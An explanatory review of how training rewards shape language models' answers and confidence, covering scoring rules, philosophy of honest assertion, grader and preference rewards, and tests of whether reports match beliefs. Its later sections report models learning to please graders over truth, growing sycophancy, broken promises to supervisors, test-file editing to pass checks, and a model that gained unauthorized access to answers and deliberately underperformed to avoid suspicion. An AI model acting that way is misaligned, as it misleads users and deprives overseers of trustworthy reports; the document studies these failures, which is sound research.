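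Damani and colleagues trained a model that came close to such a constant. They took a model already trained for correctness and used the Brier reward to train only its analysis and confidence. On HotpotQA, its ECE was a respectable 0.08, but its AUROC was 0.53. Its Brier score was 0.24, the same as if it had always stated its accuracy of 62% (0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24). RLCR did better, with an AUROC of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.21, but that is only a modest improvement on a constant. In Lee and Lee's Qwen2.5-7B experiment, RLCR's Brier score was 0.25, no better than if it had always said 55%.

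The reward favours informative confidences. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 30% chance on the rest, stating these figures earns 0.45 per question on average, while always saying 60% earns 0.36. But training evidently doesn't always produce the more informative confidences. On mathematics, the separate classifier was better than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.78 compared with 0.67), although both had a calibration error of 0.10.

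An overconfident model can also look calibrated by coincidence. The correctness-trained model in the HotpotQA experiments stated 85% to 100% confidence on almost everything. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, because it was right about 90% of the time there.

### Several answers, each with a probability

Even an accurate confidence describes only one answer. A customer who hears "one week, 40%" can't tell whether the other 60% is mostly on two weeks or on ten. A model can answer the question again, but its confidences may be inconsistent. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the confidences in competing answers added up to about 100% on HotpotQA but to more than 100% on unfamiliar datasets.

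Puri and colleagues extended RLCR to a list of K different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared gap between confidence and correctness. Each confidence has its own Brier score, so the best one is again the true probability, and the expected reward is

Σ pᵢ − (1/K) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

This increases with each pᵢ, so the best list contains the K most likely answers. With K = 3, the best report in the repair example is one week at 40%, ten weeks at 30% and two weeks at 20%. It omits only three weeks, which has the remaining 10%.

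On the medical dataset, the model's first diagnosis was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01, but it was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR. On the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the first answer's ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Low totals would have earned a higher reward, but the model didn't learn to give them during training.

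Letting a model assign its remaining probability to other answers can improve calibration. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked models to list all plausible answers with probabilities that add up to 100%, including a "none of the above" option for open questions. They trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with an RLCR-style reward and a penalty for totals other than 100%. On open questions, Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.254 when it gave a single answer and confidence. Its accuracy was almost unchanged at about 34%. The other two models improved in the same way.

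Their reward, as they describe it, scores only the confidence in the top answer. It therefore elicits the same answer and confidence as RLCR, and the remaining answers help the model reason. In the repair example, a model that gives one week its correct 40% gets the same reward whether it puts 30% on ten weeks or on three weeks. A reader who wants to rely on the other probabilities needs a reward that scores them too.

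### Answers that are hard to check

RLCR works only on questions whose answers can be marked right or wrong. Damani and colleagues restricted their mathematics training to problems with numerical answers because errors by the automatic checker could destabilize training. A long answer may have no single verdict, since some of its sentences can be true and others false.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to add a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a factual text. A language model scored each sentence's accuracy by comparing it with Wikipedia pages or search results, and the reward was based on log loss. On three sets of topics, a version of Llama-3-8B trained this way had a lower calibration error than LUQ, an earlier method that writes several texts and measures how well they agree. The error was 8.2%, compared with 21.5% for LUQ, on the topics the model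 had trained on, and 11.1% compared with 29.5% and 5.1% compared with 23.2% on the other two sets. The trained model was also about 20 times as fast as LUQ, because it needs to write only one text.

Log loss on the confidence alone would again reward a model for writing obvious falsehoods with zero confidence, or trivial truths with full confidence. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues added rewards for informative and properly formatted text, and found that the trained models' answers were as long and as accurate as before. But the confidence in each sentence estimates the checker's verdict. During reinforcement learning, they used a copy of the model being trained as the checker, because querying a stronger model for every sentence would have been too expensive.

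## When the rewarded answer is an honest one

A suitable reward gives a model an incentive to accurately report the answer it considers most likely, the mean of its belief distribution, or its confidence. Whether that report is also honest depends on what honesty requires of a speaker who isn't sure.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if the speaker thinks no other answer is more probable. In the repair example, the honest answer is "one week", at 40%. An honest answer can still be false. In one of their examples, a football referee wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes, ignores their correct report that a player was onside, and rules out the goal. The call is honest because it matches the referee's belief.

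They also prove that, in suitable settings, a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones. The proof assumes that the agent's observations settle the question, so that an accurate model of the world would give the true answer a probability of 100%. The mean, median and mode of such a belief are the same. The result therefore doesn't apply to questions on which even the best-informed speaker would be unsure.

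### Four meanings of a question

According to Friedl and colleagues, a speaker who thinks several answers are possible can understand a question in at least four ways. The table applies each of these to the repair and adds a loss that elicits the resulting answer.

| What the customer might mean | Honest report | Loss that elicits it |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a duration that you believe to be the right one? | No, if believing takes more than 50% | Penalty of 1 for wrong answers, 0 for abstaining |
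| How likely is each duration? | 40%, 20%, 10% and 30% | Log loss or Brier score |
| What duration do you expect on average? | 4.1 weeks | Squared error |
| What is your best guess? | One week | Zero-one loss |

Friedl and colleagues adopt the last meaning and say that the others would need a different definition of honesty. They study plain statements rather than probabilities because plain statements are conceptually simpler and because language models mostly communicate with people in ordinary sentences.

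For each meaning of the question, some loss makes the honest report the best one. A reward that depends on the true outcome conflicts with honesty only when it elicits a different statistic from the one the questioner wants. Other meanings are possible too. For example, a customer who asks how long to rent a car for probably wants a high quantile, and in that case "ten weeks" is an honest answer.

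### How sure a speaker has to be

Friedl and colleagues' definition sets no minimum probability. If a model gives one answer 2% and every other answer 1%, the 2% answer counts as honest, even if the model states it without hedging. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, defend a similar view of what people assert. In one of their cases, 1,500 colleagues have one lottery ticket each and Claire has 500. If someone asks who will win, "It'll be Claire" sounds fine, although her chance is only 25%. In another, a game-show contestant admits they don't know when the Seven Years' War began, but has to guess and says that it started in 1760.

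Most philosophers who write about assertion set a higher standard. Timothy Williamson holds that people must assert only what they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes the main evidence for this view. "How do you know?" is nearly always a fair response to a statement, and "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd. Many people also find it wrong to say flatly that a particular lottery ticket will lose, however large the lottery. If they are right, no penalty for wrong answers can make a model assert only what it should, because for any confidence threshold below 100%, a ticket in a large enough lottery is more likely to lose than the threshold requires.

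Mandelkern and Dorst reply that the absurd sentences would also support a standard that is too strict. "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life on it" sounds just as odd, and nobody thinks speakers should bet their lives on everything they say. They suggest that a speaker has to act as if certain while making a statement, but may admit doubts immediately before or after it. They concede that they can't explain why such a convention would exist. If it does, the listener learns almost nothing about the speaker's confidence from a flat statement, because speakers use the same words for a 25% guess and a 99% conviction.

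Experiments have not settled the dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early studies by John Turri supported the knowledge standard. Participants mostly said that a collector whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex should not tell a guest that she has one. Later studies found that most people accept a false statement if the speaker had good reasons for it. Marsili and Wiegmann explained the conflict by an ambiguity in "should", which can refer to what would serve the collector's aims or to what the rules of conversation allow. But the speakers in these cases have strong evidence and are unlucky, so little follows about a best guess held with 40% confidence. The closest result is Markus Kneer's finding that people don't consider a hunch a good enough basis for a statement.

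The standard may also depend on the stakes. In an example from the same encyclopedia, a cook has an uncertain memory that a defrosted curry contains no cheese. Saying so may be fine if the guest mildly dislikes cheese, but not if the guest has a deadly allergy. Raising the penalty for wrong answers likewise raises the confidence needed to answer. With a penalty of 1, the cook should speak if more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 999, only if more than 99.9% sure.

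### When a best guess is a lie

Philosophers usually define lying as asserting something one believes to be false. This definition doesn't fit a mechanic who gives "one week" a probability of 40%, and so neither fully believes nor fully disbelieves it. Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, proposes that a statement is a lie if the speaker is more confident that it is false than that it is true. If the mechanic says flatly that the repair will take one week, the answer is honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition but a lie by Marsili's. The two definitions never conflict like this on yes-or-no questions, because the more likely of two answers always has a probability of at least 50%.

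In 2017 Krauss proposed that a statement is a lie only if the speaker expects it to make the listener's belief less accurate. Suppose the customer gives a one-week repair a 10% probability. If the mechanic's statement raises this to 60%, the customer's expected Brier score, by the mechanic's own probabilities, improves from 0.33 to 0.28. If the customer is more trusting and moves to 90%, the score worsens to 0.49. The same statement can therefore be a lie to one customer but not to another.

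Marsili objects that someone who repeats a falsehood to a listener already certain of it does no further damage but is still lying. This is a good objection to Krauss's test as a definition of lying, but the test remains useful for judging reports because it depends on what a listener will conclude from them.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the speaker hedges. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle point out in *Hedging and the Norm of Belief* that people use "I believe" to weaken a claim. Jung (2026) argues in *Gradual Lies* that belief, commitment to a statement, and lying all come in degrees. "My best guess is one week" commits the mechanic to much less than "It will take one week", and it is true even if the mechanic is only 40% confident in that estimate. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a language model should likewise say it is certain only if its degree of belief is very high.

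All these accounts assume a speaker with beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text may not have any. A belief is defective if it is false, but an internal state of such a model is defective only if it predicts the text badly. Further training that rewards truthfulness could turn these states into beliefs. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, a model trained only to predict text can mislead its users but can't be dishonest.

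### How an accurate summary can mislead

A report can summarize a belief accurately and still leave out most of it. A mechanic who gives a mean of three weeks may be certain of three weeks, or may think one week and five weeks equally likely. Omission alone isn't dishonest, since every short answer leaves something out. By Krauss's test, though, the omission does damage if the uncertain mechanic expects the customer to conclude that the repair will take about three weeks.

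A speaker can also report a value they are sure is false. A demographer may expect a family to have 2.3 children on average while being certain that no family has 2.3. Squared error rewards this answer, but the flat statement "This family has 2.3 children" counts as dishonest on Friedl and colleagues' account and as a lie on Marsili's. Listeners often accept such numbers as approximate, and a family with 2.3 expected children may well have two. Reading the number as approximate helps less in the repair example. The model gives three weeks a probability of 10% and rules out everything between three weeks and ten, so even "about four weeks" is probably false.

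Finally, a speaker can answer a different question from the one the listener has in mind. "Ten weeks", the 75% quantile, is a possible duration and a sensible answer for someone renting a car. A customer who wanted a best guess will wrongly conclude that the mechanic thinks ten weeks is the most likely outcome.

Naming the statistic prevents this misunderstanding. "Allow ten weeks" is clear, and "I'd expect 2.3 children on average" is true. Even then, a single number leaves out part of the belief, since many different beliefs have a mean of 2.3.

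### Honest answers that can't all be true

The definition of honesty also depends on how a speaker divides a subject into questions. Suppose a customer asks a mechanic which part has failed and how long the repair will take, and the mechanic has these beliefs:

| | One week | Two weeks | Three weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | 0% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Clutch | 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
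| Total | 40% | 30% | 30% | 100% |

The most probable part is the gearbox and the most probable duration is one week. Each answer is honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, but the mechanic is certain that they aren't both true. If the customer asks for the part and the duration together, the honest answer is "the clutch, one week", which has a probability of 40%.

A reward can favour either pair, depending on how it counts.

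| Answers | Expected score with one point for each correct answer | Expected score with one point only if both are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gearbox, one week | **1.0** | 0 |
| Gearbox, two weeks | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Clutch, one week | 0.8 | **0.4** |

If each correct answer earns a point, the impossible pair has the highest expected score because, in every case, exactly one of its two answers is right. A language model that has learned these probabilities can avoid the contradiction by writing both answers in one text, since it gives "one week" a probability of zero after "gearbox". But if two users ask the two questions in separate conversations, greedy decoding produces the impossible pair.

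The problem arises even with yes-or-no questions about a single quantity. In the original repair example, the model's best guess is one week, but if the customer asks whether the repair will take one week, the more probable answer is no (60%). It is also no for two weeks (80%), three weeks (90%) and ten weeks (70%). All four answers are honest by the definition, and together they rule out every possible duration.

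Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, accept that a good guess depends on the question. In their example, a student with places at four law schools has a 38% chance of choosing Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" is a good guess about where the student will go, while "not Yale" is a good guess about whether the student will go to Yale. They argue that guessers trade accuracy against informativeness, so "Yale or Harvard" is also acceptable. But a guess that includes one answer should also include every more likely one. In the repair example, this rule allows "one or ten weeks" but not "one to three weeks", although both have a probability of 70%. The second leaves out ten weeks, which is more likely than either two or three.

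In *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry*, Teague objects that people often answer a large question by splitting it into smaller ones. This makes sense only if the answers to the parts must fit the answer to the whole. Teague therefore suggests that guesses about a question and its parts should be compatible.

In the gearbox example, if the mechanic's answers are compatible, at least one is not the most probable and so is not honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition. If the mechanic answers the whole question with "the clutch, one week", the answer about the part has to be "the clutch", although the gearbox is more likely. If the mechanic says "the gearbox" instead, the answer to the whole question has a probability of at most 30%, compared with 40% for "the clutch, one week". It seems better to choose one combined answer and say how likely it is than to give separate answers that the speaker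 knows to be incompatible.

### Long answers

Long texts raise the same issue on a larger scale. Mandelkern and Dorst describe a host with 98 acceptances for a party. Each guest independently has a 1% chance of not coming. The probability that all 98 come is only 37%, but "Ninety-eight" still seems a fine answer when someone asks how many guests to expect. It is also the most likely number, though only slightly more likely than 97.

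Suppose a model writes a biography with 50 claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true. Each claim is honest on its own, even by Marsili's definition. But the biography has only a 0.5% chance of being completely correct, and the model should expect five errors. A single statement that all 50 claims are true would be a lie by the same definition. Philosophers call a version of this the preface paradox, after authors who stand by every sentence of a book but expect it to contain mistakes. A warning that about five of the claims are probably wrong would be honest and useful, although it wouldn't identify which ones.

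A confidence for each sentence shows which sentences are doubtful but not how their errors are connected. Suppose ten sentences each have a 90% chance of being true. If their errors are independent, there is a 35% chance that all ten are true. If the only doubt is whether the model has confused two people with the same name, there is a 90% chance that all ten are true and a 10% chance that all ten are false.

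The scoring method in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) has this limitation because the agent holds a joint belief about several facts but reports only the average for each fact separately. In the gearbox example, the mechanic would report 60% for the gearbox and 40% for one week. A reader who assumed independence would give the pair a probability of 24%, when the mechanic's probability is zero.

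### If the listener knows the loss

One might reply that a report deceives nobody who knows the loss. If a garage announces that its estimates are 75% quantiles, "ten weeks" is an accurate answer to a question that everyone understands. The contestant's guess about the Seven Years' War is similarly acceptable because the host knows it is a guess. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general version of this idea by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, in which the standard for an assertion depends partly on what the speaker and listener can reasonably assume they both believe, for example about how much information is available.

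This reply works when both sides share the assumption, but users of a language model rarely know how developers trained it. Developers may not even have a single loss to tell them about, since an answer can result from next-word training, several kinds of reward and a decoding method. People also pass answers on, and a customer may tell an employer "ten weeks" without mentioning that it was a quantile.

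Knowing the loss also doesn't make the report informative. In Gneiting's simulated market, percentage error rewards forecasts near zero. A trader who knows this won't be misled by such a forecast but will learn nothing about the price from it. Similarly, a user who knows that a faulty confidence reward favours wrong answers given with zero confidence still doesn't have the model's best answer.

### If the model reports every probability

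Another reply is that a model should report its full set of probabilities, from which the customer can compute a mean, a mode or any quantile. Strictly proper scoring rules reward such a report. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) quotes Matheson and Winkler, who wrote in 1976 that in elicitation these rules serve to encourage careful and "honest" assessments. (The incentive works for assessors who care only about their expected score and not about risk.)

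Reporting the probability of every answer works well for a single question with a few possible answers. It avoids impossible values, and the model doesn't have to guess which statistic the customer wants. But it is too long for most conversations. *The logic of guesses* uses the population of the European Union as an example. Few people would describe their belief as a bell curve with a mean of 300 million and a standard deviation of 50 million. They would say something like "between 200 and 400 million", a range that contains about 95% of the probability.

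A shorter report can keep the most important parts of the belief. "Most likely one week, but there's a 30% chance of ten" gives the customer the best guess and a warning about the worst case. Deciding what to leave out still requires some idea of what the customer needs. Someone choosing between a one-week and a two-week car rental, for example, would also want to know the probability of two weeks.

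The number of probabilities also grows quickly with the number of claims in an answer. Twenty claims that can each be true or false have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a full report would need a probability for every one. *Prior knowledge elicitation* notes that even a single full distribution is hard for human experts to give all at once. A language model could instead supply many samples of its whole answer, which would show the connections between claims, but the user would have to read or summarize the samples.

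Some beliefs may not fit a single probability distribution. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) defines a forecaster as precise if one distribution can express the forecaster's belief, and studies how to elicit forecasts from those who aren't precise. For example, a mechanic might be able to say only that a part has a 20% to 60% chance of being in stock. Ordinary scoring rules require one number, and reporting 40% would make the mechanic's belief seem more exact than it is.

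## When the reward depends on a grader's verdict

The rewards so far compare the model's report with the true outcome. During training, though, the reward depends on whether a human or automated grader judges the answer to be right. A loss elicits a summary of the model's beliefs about whatever the loss depends on, so a reward based on verdicts elicits a summary of its beliefs about verdicts. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0, the expected reward is the probability that the grader accepts the answer, so the best report is the answer the grader is most likely to accept.

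Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being correct and answer B 40%, and the grader misjudges a random 20% of answers. The chances of acceptance are

A: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

B: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%.

A is still the best report. In general, if the grader's error rate is e and an answer has probability p of being correct, the grader accepts it with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. This rises with p as long as e is below one half, so random errors don't change which answer is best.

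The grader's errors do change the best confidence to report. Under the RLCR reward from an earlier section, the model should state 56% for A, and only 80% for an answer it is certain of. A developer who knows the error rate can recover the model's actual confidence in A from the stated 56%: (0.56 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.6. The errors affect abstention more. With a penalty of 9 for rejected answers, answering is better than abstaining only if the chance of acceptance is above 90%. That chance is never more than 80%, so the model should always abstain, even when it is certain.

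Suppose the grader shares a common misconception and accepts B 70% of the time and A 30%, and the model has learned these rates. Reporting B then earns the highest expected reward, although the model still assigns A a higher probability of being true. With a confidence reward, the best report is "B, 70%". If the same grader also checks the model's calibration, the calibration will look perfect.

A grader can cause the same problem without favouring either answer. Suppose it accepts every correct answer, 10% of wrong answers that are short, and 60% of wrong answers that are long and technical. If A is short and has a 60% chance of being correct, and B is long and technical and has a 40% chance, the grader accepts A with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64% and B with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%.

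### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report facts that its graders can't see. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge which predicted footage looks good. Some sequences would tamper with the camera so that the diamond seems safe after a theft. To predict that footage, the system must in some sense know about the tampering, but the people watching would not.

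One could train the system to answer questions about simple scenes, where people know what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully about complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two ways of answering that would do well in this training. A "direct translator" puts the system's own understanding of the scene into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage. If the people labelling scenes ever make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake. Otherwise, the two have the same loss, and it isn't obvious which one training would find.

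### What correct feedback leaves open

Friedl and colleagues turned this argument into theorems. In their setting, an agent earns 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's and 0 otherwise. They call the evaluator's mistakes learnable if, given what the agent can observe, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely true answer. In the examples above, the grader with the misconception makes learnable mistakes, but the one who errs at random does not.

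If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes on some training questions, every agent that performs optimally gives the evaluator's answers to those questions instead of its own best guesses. In the proof, an optimal agent matches the evaluator because that earns the highest reward. It doesn't believe the mistaken answers it gives because, by an earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt, an agent that performs optimally under every change of circumstances must have an accurate model of its environment.

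Better graders would remove this incentive, but they would not determine whether the agent learns to report its beliefs or to predict the evaluator. As in the earlier example of the mechanic who checks every answer, both kinds of agent earn the same reward until the evaluator makes a mistake. Friedl and colleagues proved that if a training method does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce the one that predicts the evaluator.

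The theorem applies to training methods that are "indifferent" between two agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, the method could produce either. It shows that correct feedback can't rule out the wrong agent, but not how likely that agent is. Real training methods may be more likely to produce one of the two for other reasons, such as which is easier for a network to learn. According to the paper's abstract, no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. This is a stronger claim than the theorem, and it follows only if all such strategies are indifferent.

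The result also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to provide feedback. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to the vault problem, describes another proposal, which would reward a model for being sensitive to what is really happening. If the diamond is safe in one scene and stolen in another, but the footage is identical, a human simulator has to give the same answer for both.

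Some of the assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning for both. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2021 paper, describes learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. The theorem about learnable mistakes also assumes that the agent's answer affects only its reward, but a chatbot's answer can change what its user does next.

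### What a preference loss elicits

Developers also train chatbots on comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers and picks the better one. A reward model, usually a second network, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score u. The standard formula, named after Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b:

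q(a, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b)))).

Training minimizes log loss on the rater's choice. Because log loss is strictly proper, expected loss is lowest when q(a, b) equals P(a, b), the true probability that a rater prefers a to b, which makes the difference in scores ln(P/(1 − P)). If 70% of raters choose B over A, B's score should be ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher. The loss elicits a belief about raters, and whether B is true matters only if it affects their choices.

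With three or more answers, a single score for each usually can't reproduce all the pairwise probabilities. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the scores then rank answers by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another answer. The name comes from a voting rule. To see why, set the slope of the loss with respect to u(a) to zero. Apart from a small term that keeps the scores finite, this gives

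Σ q(a, b) = Σ P(a, b),

where both sums run over the other answers b. The predicted number of wins therefore equals the actual number for every answer, and an answer with a higher score has more predicted wins. (The theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair equally likely to come up for comparison.)

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

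| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most raters think A is the best answer. Without C in the data, A would win. The majority could also make A win by pretending to prefer C to B, since B's average would then fall to 40% and C's would rise to only 50%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport this way. Training the reward model to predict choices accurately doesn't encourage raters to choose sincerely.

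Comparisons also leave out how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that reading about it makes the chatbot one unit less useful to 80% of customers and 20 units more useful to the other 20%. The average is a gain of 3.2 units, but 80% of comparisons go against the grant, so its score is 1.39 lower than that of other content. If customers rated usefulness in units instead, training with squared error would push the score towards the mean, and the chatbot would mention the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. Comparisons and ratings do rank answers the same way if the differences between raters amount to the same kind of random noise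 for every answer.

Raters may also disagree because they are following different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, then tested the models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to get harmful responses. A reward model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases, one trained on the harmlessness data in 3.7%, and one trained on both in 25.1%. The researchers then had a reward model output a distribution of scores for each answer. This model's rate was 13.4% when they compared answers by the 1% quantile of the distribution and 32.1% when they did not, so the improvement came from choosing a cautious summary.

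### Confident tone and agreement

A rater who can't check an answer may judge it by its tone. Suppose two versions of an answer differ only in whether they hedge, and 60% of raters choose the confident one. The confident version then scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. Reinforcement learning amplifies this preference. With a penalty of weight β for diverging from the starting model, the earlier formula multiplies the odds of the confident version by e^(0.41/β), which is 58 for β = 0.1. If the starting model used each version half the time, the optimal model uses the confident one 98% of the time. The confident version earns the extra reward whether the model is 40% or 95% sure, so users can no longer infer the model's certainty from its tone.

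Agreement with the user can grow in the same way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider users who express a false belief. Let s be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(r/β) over agreeing and correcting answers, where r is the reward. If Z is the average over all answers, training changes the share by

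s(1 − s)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, s(1 − s) is close to zero, so the share typically changes little. With a heavy penalty, training favours whichever group of answers has the higher average reward. With a light penalty, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make it favour agreement. Suppose every correction earns 1, while 90% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the other 10% earn 3. Corrections have the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.3, and training favours them at β = 10. But at β = 0.5, m₁ is 41 and m₀ is 7, so training favours agreement.

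The bias in the reward can come from the raters. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Sharma and others that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness. Some raters may want to be supportive, and others may share the user's misconception, like the grader who usually accepts B. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that models become more sycophantic if the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, but they haven't tested this.

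They tested publicly available reward models on factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and less often on the others.

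The rewards therefore favoured the correction on most prompts, and a strong push towards high reward made answers more truthful on those prompts. The experiment also can't show how much of the bias came from raters, because a reward model can fail to recognize a correct answer even if its raters did. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief, and derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing. Developers could use this penalty only on prompts where they already know the user is wrong.

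### Testing whether a model follows its grader

When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves like one that follows the developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. It used four successive training stages of OpenAI's o3, from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

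The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each early and late stage on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool in a coding task that it could complete only by using that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

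| Training stage | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late-stage model broke its promise far less often in the right-hand column, whereas a model that followed the leadership would have broken it more often there. It already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task didn't make it dishonest. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty caused the large change. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

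In a version with nothing at stake, the grader and another party disagreed about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, all four stages of training showed an upward trend in siding with the grader against users, the leadership or EU law. Conflicts between two parties other than the grader showed little change. The increase was clear on short programming problems and the promise task, but results were mixed on two other tests.

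To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The change between training stages is therefore better evidence than the level at any one stage. However, that change was measured in a single training run and on mostly short tasks, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

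Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. On one style choice, beliefs about the grader shifted this model's behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a version of Kimi K2.5 trained the same way, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

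These results fit Friedl and colleagues' concern that a model may learn to predict its grader, although most of the tests measured what models did rather than what they said they believed. Højmark and colleagues cite a case closer to a false report, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

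## Testing whether reports match beliefs

Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so they compare its reports with other things those beliefs should determine, such as the model's choices, its answers to related questions or the activity inside the network. They can also supply the probabilities in the prompt, so that the belief is known, and check whether the model reports the summary that the loss favors.

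### Choices that reveal more than the stated probability

Suppose a model states a 40% probability of illness for each of 100 patients and, in separate conversations, recommends treatment for 50 of them. If it believes 40% in every case, its choices can't separate the sick from the healthy, so illness should be about equally common among those 50 and the other 50. If 60% of the patients it recommends treating turn out to be ill and only 20% of the others, its choices contain information that the stated probabilities lack.

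Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, a paper that has also circulated as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turned this idea into a statistical test. If p is the stated probability, a the action and θ the true outcome, an agent that acts on p must satisfy

P(a | p, θ) = P(a | p).

The condition holds no matter how the agent weighs different errors, and even if it overreacts to small probabilities, as people often do. It also allows random variation in the choices, as long as it is unrelated to the outcome.

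One study tested GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real health data, and the cases of fever and crying in children came from probability models built by a paediatric expert. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times. The models stated a probability in one conversation and chose between "yes", "no" and deferring the decision in another.

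The table shows how much better a program predicts the model's action when it is given the true diagnosis as well as the stated probability. Each number is the percentage reduction in the program's log loss, which should be zero if the stated probability fully captures the belief behind the action.

| Task | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | Llama-4 Scout | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 16.4 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
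| Crying | 14.8 | 11.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Fever | 12.7 | 4.7 | 8.4 | 22.8 |
| Diabetes | 2.8 | 0.2 | 12.3 | −2.4 |

Some of these gains could arise without any unreported belief. If a model is more cautious with elderly patients, and elderly patients are more often ill, its actions will predict illness. Yamin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the patient's details added to the program's inputs. Most of the gains shrank, but 12 of the 16 were still distinguishable from zero, and the largest was 15.8%. They conclude that stated probabilities often contain nearly everything relevant to the decision, but that developers should check this for each model and task.

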